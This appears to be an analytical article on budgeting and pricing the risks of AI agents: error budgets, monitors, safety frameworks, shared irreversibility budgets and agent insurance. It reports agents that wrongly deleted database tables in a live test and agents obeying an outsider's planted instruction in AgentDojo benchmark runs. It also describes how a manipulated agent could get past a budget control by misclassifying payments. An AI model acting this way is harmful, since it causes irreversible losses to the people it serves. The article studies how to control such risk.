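Two methods gave different estimates of how many attacks each group attempts in a year. The working time an attack takes suggested about 150, and past attacks suggested about 350. The model uses 200, with a range of 75 to 500. Multiplying 200 by the central estimate of 10 groups gives 2,000 attempts a year. The low estimates together give 75 and the high ones 20,000, though the two would rarely both be low or both be high. The model still needs estimates of how many attempts succeed and how much each success costs.

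There is even less data on how much AI changes these figures. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study from the same project, argues that early models of AI risk have to rely heavily on expert judgement because many of these risks have no precedent. It notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses experts in the same way for reactors.

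 argues that early models of AI risk have to rely heavily on expert judgement because many of these risks have no precedent. It points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses experts in the same way for reactors.

In the cyber paper, Murray and colleagues showed experts tasks of rising difficulty from two sets of hacking tests. For each task, they asked the experts how a factor such as the number of attackers would change if criminals had an AI system that could solve that task and all easier ones. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again.

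This takes a lot of work. The ransomware model alone required 50 such estimates from each expert. Murray and colleagues invited 43 experts, but only nine agreed, and they covered only the ransomware model. For the other eight models, a language model simulated five experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

A Monte Carlo simulation combined the experts' answers. Each run took all its values from one expert, so that someone who was pessimistic about one factor stayed pessimistic about the rest.

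In the models, the best AI systems of autumn 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest estimated increase in amateur phishing. An AI able to solve every task in the tests would raise the expected harm considerably further. No single factor explained the increase across all the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

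Human experts and the language model both estimated the ransomware model. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the experts' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the language model's. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates from the other eight models may therefore be too low, but nobody knows whether the experts' estimates were right.

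The simulated distributions also differ from the retailer's because they cover uncertainty about the average harm and leave out variation from year to year, as Murray and colleagues explain in the methodology paper. Suppose the retailer is unsure whether its disclosure rate is one per million requests or one per 250,000. Its expected loss from disclosures is then between $20,000 and $80,000 a month, but an actual month costs either nothing or at least $200,000. An operator that mistook the $80,000 for a VaR would set aside far too little.

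### Whether such figures are falsely precise

These figures are guesses, though they look like measurements. Nobody has observed how solving a hacking puzzle changes the success rate of ransomware. Multiplying a dozen guesses and simulating the result thousands of times produces a smooth curve, which an executive may trust more than the guesses deserve.

Murray and colleagues agree that the uncertainty is large, and advise against using their exact numbers for decisions for now. Their main reply is that numbers let readers identify what they disagree with and work out how much it matters. Someone who believes that 80% of the ransomware groups both lock and steal data, instead of 40%, can work out that the count would double from ten to about twenty. They couldn't do this if the model used only the word "some" instead of a number.

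They also argue that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts that damage will grow tenfold and it stays flat, somebody should review the model, whereas a prediction of a "significant" increase is consistent with almost any outcome. To check their reviewers, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, and he objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring, but he might still have accepted a wrong estimate that had not been deliberately falsified.

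The reply about disagreement is convincing. The reply about proving models wrong is weaker. Numbers can be refuted in principle, but this is hard in practice because AI systems, criminals and defences all change at once, and few attacks come with a reliable record of whether AI helped. Murray and colleagues recognise this problem and hope to publish predictions ahead of experiments that compare people working with and without AI, but there are no results yet.

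Murray and colleagues suggest that their results can still support relative comparisons, such as which risks to deal with first. Even that needs care. In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the models estimated that AI lowered the expected harm. Part of the reason was that the language model gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the original estimates had. The formula they use for the mean of a quantity shows how this can happen:

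mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the most likely number of attackers is 10, but it could be anything from 1 to 40, and the mean is 13.5. If an estimator becomes more confident and narrows the range to between 5 and 15, keeping 10 as the most likely number, the mean falls to 10. The expected harm then falls by about a quarter, even though the estimator doesn't believe that attackers are any less likely to strike.

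An operator can check whether a decision changes when a guess moves within its plausible range. At one disclosure per 500,000 requests, restricted data access was already the cheapest of the retailer's three configurations, and including bad updates in the model only strengthens the case for it. The retailer can therefore choose it without knowing whether one update in 200 or one in 2,000 is bad.

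If ordinary disclosures are ten times rarer, the cheaper option depends on the guessed rate of bad updates. Staff review is about $2,000 a month cheaper than restricted access when one update in 200 is bad, but about $25,000 more expensive when one in 100 is. Simulation can't settle which rate is right, so the retailer would learn more by running each update on stored requests before release and checking whose files the agent opens.

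## Setting a budget and acting when it is spent

Running updates on stored requests would improve the retailer's estimates, but staff would still need to know how much risk is too much. Suppose the board says it will tolerate only "limited" losses from leaked customer files. Nobody can check a month's records against the word "limited". (The retailer's figures are still illustrative.)

### From a tolerance to a working limit

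To set a limit they can check, staff have to decide which harm it covers, the unit for measuring it, and the period it applies to. They also have to choose a risk measure and a confidence level, and leave room for errors in their estimates.

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer a tolerance that combines a probability, a loss and a period. For example, the retailer might accept less than a 5% chance of losing over $1 million in a year. Where a harm is hard to price, they attach the probability to a described event instead, as the retailer could for the customer who is hiding from a violent former partner. American aviation regulators set this kind of limit for catastrophic failures, at less than one per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of nonstop flight by one aircraft.

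The same risk can get very different scores if the scale doesn't specify a time period. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) describes defining an appetite for risk as the most challenging part of the process. Departments that use the toolkit score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiply the two scores. The likelihood scale gives ranges of probability but no time period. The refund agent has an 18% chance of at least one disclosure in a month, which scores 2, and a 91% chance in a year, which scores 5. A $200,000 loss scores 3 for impact, so the total is 6 over a month or 15 over a year.

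The choice of measure can also determine whether the agent passes. Suppose the retailer sets a monthly limit of $250,000 on disclosure losses. The agent meets this limit if the retailer uses 95% VaR, which is $200,000, but breaches it if the retailer uses 95% ES, which is about $275,000.

To pass on ES, the retailer would have to reduce disclosures from one per 500,000 requests to about one per 616,000. The agent would keep passing on VaR until disclosures reached one per 281,000, nearly 80% more often than now, and then the VaR would jump to $400,000. ES is the better choice here because it rises steadily as disclosures become more common. The retailer should choose its measure before seeing the results, so that nobody is tempted to pick the one that passes.

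Multiplying the $250,000 monthly limit by twelve gives a yearly limit of $3 million, which is too high. The agent's 95% VaR for a whole year is only $1 million, because bad months rarely come one after another.

The estimates may also be wrong. If the true disclosure rate is twice the estimate, the monthly ES is about $435,000. To stay under $250,000 even then, the retailer would need an estimated rate of about one disclosure per 1.2 million requests. Banerjee and Raju propose a similar margin, subtracting the possible error from the permitted probability. If an operator accepts a 5% chance of exceeding its limit, and its estimate of that chance could be two percentage points too low, it has to keep the estimate at or below 3%.

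### Counting failures against an error budget

For common failures, a count is easier to use than a distribution of losses. The formula for an error budget is:

permitted failures = (1 − target success rate) × number of decisions

If the retailer wants the agent to get 99.5% of its 100,000 monthly decisions right, the budget is 500 failures a month. The agent's 400 wrong refunds use 80% of that. Telukunta and colleagues apply the same formula to AI agents generally, and also count policy breaches, actions outside an agent's assigned scope, and cost overruns as failures.

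The 80% figure is an uncertain estimate. When the clerks checked 2,000 random requests, they could only place the failure rate between 0.17% and 0.79%. That is between 170 and 790 failures a month, or 34% to 158% of the budget. Checking every flagged request and 5% of the rest narrows the range to between 68% and 104% of the budget, so the agent may still have exceeded it.

When staff discover failures late, the remaining budget looks larger than it is. If they know of only 120 wrong refunds by the end of the month, the budget appears 24% used. A monitor that fails silently could make it appear unspent.

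The budget also grows with volume. In December, when requests double to 200,000, the formula allows 1,000 failures, but the retailer may not be able to afford twice the loss. An operator that wants to cap the total harm should limit the number of failures as well as the rate.

The biggest problem is that the count gives every failure the same weight. One disclosure costs as much as 3,333 wrong refunds, which is more than six months' budget, but it only raises the count from 400 to 401.

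### Weighting failures by severity

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, tries to solve this by giving severe failures more weight. A critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1, and a low one as 0.5. The budget is a maximum number of weighted failures per 1,000 requests. It is 1 for critical decisions such as granting credit, 5 for customer service, 20 for internal tools, and 100 for experiments. The share of the budget used is:

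share used = weighted failures per 1,000 requests / budget per 1,000 requests

Below 50%, a system is "healthy". From 50% to 80% it is "elevated", from 80% to 100% it is in "warning", and above 100% it has breached its budget.

Bajaj's worked example covers three systems at a financial company. For the credit system, the published result doesn't follow from the formula.

| System | Requests | Weighted failures | Budget per 1,000 | Published result | Result from the formula |
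|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit decisions | 100,000 | 5 | 1 | 50%, warning | 5%, healthy |
| Customer chatbot | 500,000 | 4 | 5 | 0.16%, healthy | 0.16%, healthy |
| Internal search | 50,000 | 0 | 20 | 0%, healthy | 0%, healthy |

The credit system had one critical failure and one high-severity failure, for a weighted total of 5. Over 100,000 requests, that is 0.05 per 1,000, or 5% of the budget. Even the published figure of 50% would put the system in "elevated", not "warning".

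The error matters because Bajaj uses the example to argue that weighting triggers an alarm after only two serious failures. Under the actual formula, the credit system could have 33 critical failures in a month and stay within its budget. An operator that found this unacceptable would need much larger weights or a much smaller budget.

The refund agent has the same problem. As a customer service system, it is allowed 500 weighted failures a month. If wrong refunds count as medium, they use 80% of the budget, and a disclosure adds only 0.6 percentage points. Weighting failures by cost would give a disclosure a weight of 3,333, so one would use more than six times the month's budget. The balance would then depend almost entirely on whether a disclosure had happened, and staff would learn nothing from it about wrong refunds.

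It is better to keep two budgets, one limiting the number of wrong refunds and the other setting an ES limit for disclosures. Weights are more useful for failures of similar severity, such as refunds of different sizes.

Bajaj sensibly recommends that an operator set the budget with its lawyers and product staff before choosing a model. An operator that chooses the model first is likely to set the budget at whatever that model can meet.

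### Pairing a risk signal with a safeguard

An error budget is spent only after failures have happened. Campos and colleagues want operators to act earlier, by pairing each key risk indicator (KRI) with a key control indicator (KCI). When the KRI reaches its threshold, the safeguard measured by the KCI must reach a matching one.

Suppose the retailer will accept an expected loss of $8,000 a month from wrong refunds. In a normal month, 400 wrong refunds would cost $24,000 if nobody stopped any, so its monitor and clerks have to catch two thirds of them. If gift claims rise from 10% to 40% of requests, wrong refunds rise to 700 and would cost $42,000. The rule is therefore that the monitor and clerks must catch at least 81% of wrong refunds when gift claims reach 40%.

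The monitor and clerks catch 80%. If the retailer can't improve that, it can calculate the highest share of gift claims that keeps the loss under $8,000 (about 37%) and send any above that to staff. Campos and colleagues write that setting any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the safeguard threshold determines the third. They add that developers of the most advanced models have few safeguards against the worst risks, so in practice the safeguards are often fixed and the developer can only limit the model's capabilities.

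The rule's reliability depends on how well the safeguard is measured. The retailer's clerks could establish only that the monitor catches between 61% and 94% of wrong refunds. To be confident that the monitor meets the 81% threshold, the retailer needs the bottom of that range to be above 81%, which means checking many more cases.

### What AI developers have committed to

Developers of advanced models publish safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks such as a model helping someone build biological weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria in December 2025. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

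All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, the same problem the retailer had with "limited". Most developers also used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development.

A developer that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, with 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis, the part that includes tolerances and thresholds. One explanation Stelling and colleagues offer is that companies can copy governance from older industries, while methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI are still being developed.

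The assessment and the framework it uses as its standard, by Campos and colleagues, both come from SaferAI, so a low score may partly reflect disagreement with SaferAI about what such a policy should contain. The scores also cover what companies wrote down, and their practice could be better or worse.

California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but a violation is hard to prove when the framework's threshold is too vague to measure. Developers also revise their frameworks, so the scores describe them as they stood at the end of 2025. Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification.

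### Dividing a budget among components

An operator may want to divide its risk budget among the parts of a system so that it knows which part to fix when the total is too high. Banerjee and Raju's CENTRY splits the budget among datasets, hardware and models, and treats the total risk as roughly the sum of the three. The operator intervenes when any component exceeds its own budget, even if the total is still acceptable. When two components cause a loss together, the operator's rating procedure determines how much of the loss is attributed to each. If poor training data and a weak model together cause a disclosure, the choice of procedure could affect which team has to act.

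Banerjee and Raju prove that, under certain conditions, all three components will stay within budget over a chosen period with a chosen probability. To do this, they add up the chances of every possible breach. Over 30 days, the retailer would have 90 possible breaches, one for each component on each day. If it wanted 95% confidence, sharing the permitted 5% equally would leave about 0.056% for each.

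The first condition is that the operator's estimates of these chances are accurate enough, which here means no more than 0.056 percentage points too low. An event with a daily chance of 0.056% happens about once in five years, so the retailer would need decades of records to check its estimates. The second condition is that some available restriction always brings the estimated risk down far enough.

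A separate guarantee covers systems that run indefinitely. It assumes that restrictions reduce any overspending on average, but whether they do is much of what an operator would want to find out. The guarantee applies to risk as CENTRY rates it, so it limits actual harm only if those ratings track harm well. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that operators must establish such conditions for each deployment.

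The components' expected losses add up to the system's expected loss when each loss belongs to only one component. Expected shortfall (ES) doesn't add up this way, because components rarely have their worst months together. A common solution in finance is Euler allocation, which assigns each component a share of the total based on how much the total would rise if that component grew slightly. For ES, a component's share is its average loss during the whole system's worst 5% of months.

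The retailer could use this to divide its disclosure risk between ordinary disclosures and bad updates, assuming that one update in 200 is bad.

| Illustrative monthly figures | Ordinary disclosures | Bad updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $40,000 | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| 95% ES, each measured alone | about $275,000 | $600,000 | about $875,000 if added |
| 95% ES, Euler allocation | about $260,000 | $600,000 | about $860,000 |

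The Euler charges add up to the true total, while the separate figures add up to more. The charge for ordinary disclosures is lower than their separate figure because a tenth of the worst months now include a bad update, and in those months ordinary disclosures cost only $40,000 on average.

The two methods lead to different priorities. Bad updates account for 43% of the expected loss but 70% of the ES. A retailer that is mainly worried about its worst months would put too little effort into testing updates if it allocated its effort according to expected loss.

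However, Euler allocation depends on the part of the distribution that the retailer knows least about. If only one update in 2,000 is bad, the share of ES from bad updates falls from 70% to 18%. The team responsible for updates could reasonably object to a charge that depends so heavily on a guess.

### When the budget runs low

Telukunta and colleagues propose making an agent's autonomy depend on how much of its error budget remains:

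autonomy = g(remaining budget)

The function g can take any form, provided that less budget never leads to more autonomy. While plenty of budget remains, the operator can give the agent more freedom. As the budget runs down, people make more of the decisions, and once it is gone, the agent gains no more freedom until the budget recovers. The paper includes three studies, on agent failures, available tools and the maturity of public deployments, but none tests whether this rule reduces losses.

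The details of g matter a lot. Suppose the refund agent has no staff review and starts failing on 0.6% of requests, so it uses up its 500 permitted failures by day 25. If the retailer sent every request to staff for the remaining five days, it would spend about $67,000 to prevent 100 wrong refunds worth $6,000. If staff checked only the requests that the monitor flags, the retailer would spend about $1,000 to prevent about $4,800 of losses.

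But a safeguard whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks should be running from the first day of the month. The most useful responses to a low budget are practical for a while but too burdensome to keep up permanently. For example, freezing updates for a week or two does the retailer little harm and removes one common cause of new failures.

The retailer also needs a way to switch the agent off. The UK government recommends that departments prepare procedures to bypass or deactivate an AI system, keep backups, and regularly review the thresholds for using them. If each clerk handles 60 cases a day, the retailer would need about 56 clerks to replace the agent. If it has dismissed most of its clerks, customers will wait weeks for refunds once the agent is off, so managers will be reluctant to switch it off.

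If the budget reset on the first of the month, the agent that ran out on day 25 would regain its full freedom a few days later, even if nobody had fixed anything. Counting failures over the previous 30 days avoids the sudden reset. The agent could still alternate between restricted and unrestricted operation, because restrictions reduce failures, which restores the budget and lifts the restrictions. To prevent this, the retailer can require staff to find and fix the cause of the failures before the agent regains any autonomy.

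The rule is unsuitable for disclosures. At the current rate, 82% of months have none, so the agent would usually appear to have earned more freedom. If disclosures were twice as common, 67% of months would still have none, so the retailer should change nothing after a month without one. After a disclosure, it should immediately check whether a bad update was the cause, and cut off the agent's access to customer files until it knows.

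### Whether a budget gives permission to cause harm

At the current rate, the retailer can expect two or three disclosures a year. If it sets a budget that allows for them, it has decided in advance that strangers may receive some of its customers' files. Critics could say that this makes acceptable a harm that staff would otherwise try to prevent.

One reply is that the retailer accepts the harm anyway by running the agent. Campos and colleagues argue similarly that developers implicitly set a risk tolerance when they choose their safeguards, in a way that outsiders can't easily see. Writing down a number doesn't cause more disclosures, and it gives people something specific to object to. This reply is convincing if the retailer publishes the number, but if only the board sees it, customers are no better able to object than before.

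The critics have a stronger case about unspent budget. If the agent has made 400 of its 500 permitted mistakes, a manager might suggest checking fewer refunds because there is room for another 100. In software, error budgets are partly meant to allow this, but it is harder to defend when the mistakes harm customers. The retailer can reduce the problem by treating the budget as a maximum, so that staff still fix any fault whose harm outweighs the expense of fixing it. It should also keep hard limits, such as a ban on reading home addresses, outside the budget.

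This still leaves the retailer choosing how much risk its customers face. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should in principle set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as they do in aviation. Until regulators do, Campos and colleagues want developers to consult the public and justify any large departure from the risk levels other industries accept. The retailer could similarly ask its customers how much risk they would accept.

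### Whether staff will stop reporting failures

Each failure that a clerk reports brings the agent closer to restrictions, which may mean more work for the clerk's own team. Suppose staff normally discover and report 380 of the 400 wrong refunds, or 76% of the budget. If they reported only 240, the budget would appear 48% used, and a rule like the one from Telukunta and colleagues could give the agent more autonomy. Severity weights make the figures even easier to improve. If staff relabelled every wrong refund from medium to low under Bajaj's scheme, the share used would fall from 80% to 40%.

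Telukunta and colleagues borrow practices from software, including blameless postmortems, which are reviews that look for the cause of a failure without punishing anyone. The UK government recommends confidential feedback channels and policies to protect whistleblowers. These measures help people who fear blame, but they don't remove the incentive, because the restrictions follow even if nobody is blamed.

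Calculating the balance from a random sample, checked by people outside the team, gives better protection. If reports fall while the failure rate in the sample stays the same, the retailer knows that people have stopped reporting. Campos and colleagues recommend an audit function independent enough to challenge decisions. Seven of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on involving internal auditors.

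Random samples will rarely include a disclosure, and comparing account numbers would miss a case where the agent opened the right file but sent it to the wrong address. A clerk who reads the recipient's puzzled reply may be the only person who notices. The retailer should investigate that report immediately and count the disclosure in its risk estimate, but not in the figures it uses to judge the clerk's team.

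## Budgets shared by many agents

A clerk's report of a misdirected file concerns one agent with one budget, but a company may run dozens of agents. Limiting the loss from each agent doesn't limit their combined loss.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) gives the example of a company with fifty purchasing agents. Each agent buys for one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000. The company tolerates at most $250,000 of exposure in a trading day, and on most days the agents buy at different times and together stay below that. Then a supplier's price alert gives all of them a good reason to buy at once. If each places one order at its limit, the company commits $2.5 million without any agent breaking a rule.

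The company needs a running total that covers every agent, and it has to check that total before an order goes out. Checking the orders more carefully wouldn't help, because each one is reasonable on its own.

### How the shared balance works

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler call this total an irreversibility budget. Trusted software between the agents and the outside world handles each proposed action, such as a $20,000 order, in five steps.

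1. Estimate the loss that would remain after recovery. The company can cancel some orders or resell the goods. In the example it recovers 75% of an order's value on average, but in the worst 5% of cases it loses 52% or more. The software charges that amount, the 95% VaR, so the order's charge is $10,400.
2. Compare the charge with the balances of the agent, its team and the company.
3. Reserve the $10,400 on all three balances if there is room. This happens before the order goes out, so two agents can't both spend the same last $10,400.
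4. Confirm the charge when the order goes through, or cancel the reservation if it doesn't.
5. Refuse the order if any balance would go over its limit, or send it to a person. That person can approve it only against a separate, recorded allowance, so the budget itself doesn't grow.

The software sets the charge because a manipulated agent might describe a final payment as refundable. If the software can't identify an action, it applies the largest charge of any action type that fits.

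Dividing the $250,000 equally among the agents would be simpler, but each would get only $5,000. A typical order in the example is about $15,000, with a charge of $7,800, so most agents couldn't place even one.

A cap on total spending would treat a draft order and a signed contract alike. The alternative is to count each action against the budget according to its likely loss. In a test that mixed refundable and final actions, this let the agents do 1.8 times as much business by value as they did under a spending cap. When the types of action were similar, they did 1.2 times as much.

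### The simulation and its price

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated this company for 300 trading days of 1,000 steps each. At each step, each agent had a 0.05% chance of proposing a purchase, which rose to 5% for 50 steps after the price alert. That means about 125 proposals during those 50 steps and 24 in the rest of the day.

With only individual limits, losses after recovery exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With the shared budget they never did. (Three hundred clean runs are still consistent with an overrun rate of up to 1.3%.)

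Individual limits were enough for ten agents, but losses reached 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times with a thousand. This is mostly because losses grew in proportion to the number of agents while the tolerance stayed at $250,000. A real company with a thousand purchasing agents would probably tolerate larger losses than one with fifty.

The shared budget kept average losses near 48% of the tolerance, which follows from how the software counts each order. It deducts 52% of the order's value from the budget, while the average loss is 25%, so a fully spent budget means an average loss of 25/52 of the tolerance, with the rest left as a safety margin.

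A circuit breaker, which stops all the agents once known losses reach the limit, has no such margin. It let losses reach 1.03 times the tolerance when the company learned of them instantly, and 2.2 times when it learned of them 50 steps late. The refund agent's losses can take months to appear, so a breaker would work poorly for it.

The budget let through only 14% of the burst, and once the agents had used up the budget, even routine orders had to wait for the next period. The simulation doesn't count the money the company loses by missing a good price, so it can't show whether the budget's protection was worth these restrictions.

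Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tried several ways to reduce the harm to ordinary work. When one team misbehaved, limiting it to 60% of the budget raised the share of work that another team could complete from 48% to 89%. In another test, a person could approve up to 50 extra actions per period, which restored later work to 93% and added $75,000 of exposure. They count only unapproved losses as overruns, so they don't count this $75,000. A company that copies the arrangement should include the extra allowance when it decides how much it can afford to lose.

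### When the charges are wrong

The shared budget limits total charges, which limits actual losses only if the charges are high enough. When the software charged half the correct amount, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. Half of 52% is 26%, almost exactly the average loss, so no safety margin remained. Doubling the budget has nearly the same effect and produced overruns in 33% of runs.

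Setting charges too high is less dangerous than setting them too low, because people notice when agents can't do their work. At four times the correct charge, the agents carried out only 5% of the business they proposed. When charges are too low, losses build up while the balance still looks healthy.

The more worrying case is when the event that makes every agent buy also makes the purchases harder to undo. If fifty agents buy the same scarce part and the price then collapses, the company can recover little by reselling the parts. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler cut average recovery during the burst from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs. The average order now lost 75% of its value, but only 52% was charged to the budget. If 60% of the budget was unspent when the alert arrived, the day's losses would be about 106% of the tolerance.

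The software could raise its charges when it detects a burst, but it would have to do so almost immediately. With a delay of five steps, 39% of runs still went over budget, and a delay of ten steps was no better than having no detector. The agents propose about 25 orders in ten steps, enough to use up most of the budget at the old charges.

A shared budget withstands some kinds of deliberate abuse better than others. Splitting a large transaction into small ones defeats a limit on each transaction but gains much less against a shared budget, because the charges still add up. Getting final payments classified as refundable defeats the budget and led to overruns in 77% of runs.

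These results come from a simulation in which Mohammadi and Bindschaedler constructed the charges from the same loss distribution they used to generate the losses. A real company would have to estimate that distribution. The researchers acknowledge this and describe cautious pricing that allows for correlated losses as the main open problem.

Charging the 95% VaR of each action has another weakness, which the purchasing example doesn't show. The refund agent's disclosures are so rare that their 95% VaR is zero for a single request, so the agent could handle millions of requests without being charged for the risk of disclosure. Charging the expected loss of 40 cents per request would at least add up to the correct total of $40,000 a month (the retailer's figures are still illustrative).

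### Whether agents really act together

The case for a shared budget depends on many agents responding to the same event in the same way. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler looked for this in 38,452 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks.

The first, τ-bench, tests agents on customer service tasks. The researchers took the 165 tasks that agents had attempted at least three times and treated the attempts at each task as separate agents in the same situation. These agents took the same kind of outside action as one another, such as a payment or a deletion, far more often than they would have if the task made no difference.

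This is weak evidence by itself, because agents that receive the same request should do the same thing. The second benchmark, AgentDojo, is more informative because it includes runs in which agents with different tasks all encounter the same instruction, planted by an outsider in a shared resource. Across 35 such instructions, agents took the same outside action in an average of 84% of runs, and the lowest figure for any instruction was 48%.

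These were benchmark runs, so they don't show how often a shared event occurs at a real company or whether recovery gets worse at the same time. But they make it hard to defend treating fifty agents as fifty independent risks, particularly if they all run on the same model and read the same messages.

### Pricing each action like an insurance contract

How well a shared balance works depends on how well each action is priced. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) treats each action as a small insurance contract. The price is a reserve, a cautious estimate of how much more the company could lose from the action than from a fixed safe alternative. For a large refund, the alternative is to draft the refund and leave it for a person to approve.

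The agent can only propose actions. The software first quotes, classifying the proposal and calculating the reserve. It then binds, taking the reserve out of a limited fund and issuing a permit for that action. Finally, it commits, carrying out the action only if the permit still matches the action and the records it affects. If the fund is too low, the software uses the safe alternative or asks a person. The company doesn't get the reserve back when an action turns out to be harmless, so the fund runs down faster than it would from actual losses alone.

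In return, Chen can prove a guarantee about the total by adding up probabilities, as Banerjee and Raju do for budget breaches. For a 95% chance that losses never exceed reserves over 100 actions, each reserve can have at most a 0.05% chance of being too small. The guarantee holds even if the failures are correlated.

The guarantee becomes very expensive at high volume. The refund agent sends 100,000 replies a month, so each reserve could be too small only once in two million replies. One reply in 500,000 discloses files, which exceeds that limit, so every reply would need a reserve of at least $200,000. The retailer would have to set aside $20 billion a month against an expected loss of $40,000. Chen's method is better suited to a few large actions, such as deleting a database table.

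Chen tested the system in four settings and measured how much reserve it took to release half of the agents' authority. Authority here means the share of their actions that the agents could carry out, with more serious actions given more weight.

| Setting | Reserve needed for half the authority |
|---|---|
| Simulated refunds | 289 |
| Recorded retail tasks | 576 |
| Recorded airline tasks | 1,014 |
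| Database changes | 6,457 |

The largest figure is 22 times the smallest, and their order matches how hard the worst actions are to undo. Chen also writes that the database figure is above 8,000, so the exact ratio is doubtful. In the refund simulation, which has only five scenarios, a reserve of 400 released 63% of the authority with an average loss of $52, compared with $302 for an unrestricted agent.

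In a live test, three language models worked on a real database with a reserve of 500. No losses occurred in 30 runs, but the software could not have allowed the harmful deletions because they required reserves of more than 5,700. With a reserve of 6,500, two of the models each wrongly deleted a table in all five runs, and the third did so in two of five. The deletion required about the same reserve for every model, but the models differed in how likely they were to attempt it. A company that changes its model may therefore need a new budget even if its permissions and the reserve required for each action stay the same.

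Chen's loss figures come from assumptions written into the tests, not from claims or company accounts. The design lets several agents draw on one fund, but Chen tested only one sequence of actions at a time, so the tests don't show whether it would handle a burst like the one in the purchasing example.

### Setting premiums from agents' records

An insurer needs to know what a customer's agent does and what that customer could lose, because the same command can be harmless in a test database and very costly in a bank's. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calculates a premium from the agent's log, the customer's assets and the type of task.

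They give each logged action a score for how hard it is to reverse, and multiply it by a weighted score for factors such as how much the action affects. Reading a file therefore scores zero. They combine the average score with the average of the worst scores in the log and convert the result into a chance of failure. Multiplying this chance by the likely loss, after any deductible and policy limit, gives the expected claim. The premium adds a charge for bad outcomes:

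premium = (1 + margin) × expected claim + λ × 95% expected shortfall

λ determines how much the customer pays towards the worst cases. In one worked example, an agent repairs some date-handling code and then changes a live database without a trial run. Six of its ten actions only read files, and the database change accounts for most of the risk. With $29,200 at stake and a 22.1% chance of failure, the expected loss is $6,453 and the expected shortfall is about $18,327. With a 5% margin, λ = 0.3 and a $50 fee, the premium is $12,324, or 42% of the amount at stake, which few customers would pay when they could do a trial run first.

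Xu and colleagues' results support a similar point. A premium moves a loss to someone else without preventing it, and changing the prices in 1,000 recorded runs of coding agents did not change the expected shortfall. Intervening whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost affected 18.8% of runs and reduced the expected shortfall by 72%, to about $3,100. Intervening whenever the agent used a dangerous type of tool affected 25.7% of runs and left the expected shortfall at about $5,000.

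In a simulated portfolio of customers, charging everyone the same price for the same AI product produced an average pricing error of $17,700. Their method reduced it to $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task. They would eventually leave, and the insurer would keep the riskiest customers.

The $569 figure is too optimistic because Xu and colleagues generated the simulated logs from each task's true chance of failure, with some noise added, so the logs were bound to predict failure well. Real logs predicted failure much less accurately. Given one failed and one successful run by a coding agent, the score rated the failed run as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

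Xu and colleagues chose the loss figures by scenario, not from insurance claims, and checked their scale against 31 public events, from an $812 dispute over an Air Canada chatbot to a $2.3 billion cyberattack on a payments company. Experts accepted 295 of the 300 labels that the method assigned to logs, which supports the labels but not the dollar amounts. Xu and colleagues say their results are useful for comparing policies but shouldn't be used as actual insurance rates.

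They also limit the method to agents with a defined role, meaning fixed tasks and permissions. The refund agent would qualify, but a general assistant that may do anything its user asks would not, because no set of past logs would be comparable to its next task.

### One failure, many claims

Insurers can cover large individual losses by pooling many customers, as long as the customers don't all have losses at once. A hypothetical insurer covers 1,000 retailers, each with a refund agent like the one in the example. One monthly update in 200 is bad, and a bad update costs $6 million on average.

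If each of the 1,000 retailers writes its own updates, about five will have a bad one in a typical month, at a total cost of $30 million. More than ten will have one in only about one month out of 70. If they all depend on the same developer's update, a bad one will hit all of them at once in one month out of 200, at a total cost of $6 billion, and they will lose nothing in the other months. The expected loss is $30 million a month in both cases.

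Xu and colleagues prove that adding customers doesn't remove this kind of risk. If a shared failure has probability q, and raises the average claim from μ₀ to μ₁, then the variance of the average claim approaches:

q × (1 − q) × (μ₁ − μ₀)²

The formula doesn't include the number of customers, so in the example the standard deviation is about $423,000 per retailer however many retailers the insurer covers. If the updates were independent, it would be about $13,000 with 1,000 retailers and would keep falling as more joined.

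Better pricing doesn't solve the problem. An insurer without outside capital needs its premiums to cover its claims in most periods. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, premiums covered claims only 24% of the time with λ at 0.3. Raising λ to 1 increased this to 80%, but fewer customers would have found the insurance worth buying. For shared failures, Xu and colleagues recommend policy limits, exclusions, reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy) or government support.

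### What insurers cover in 2026

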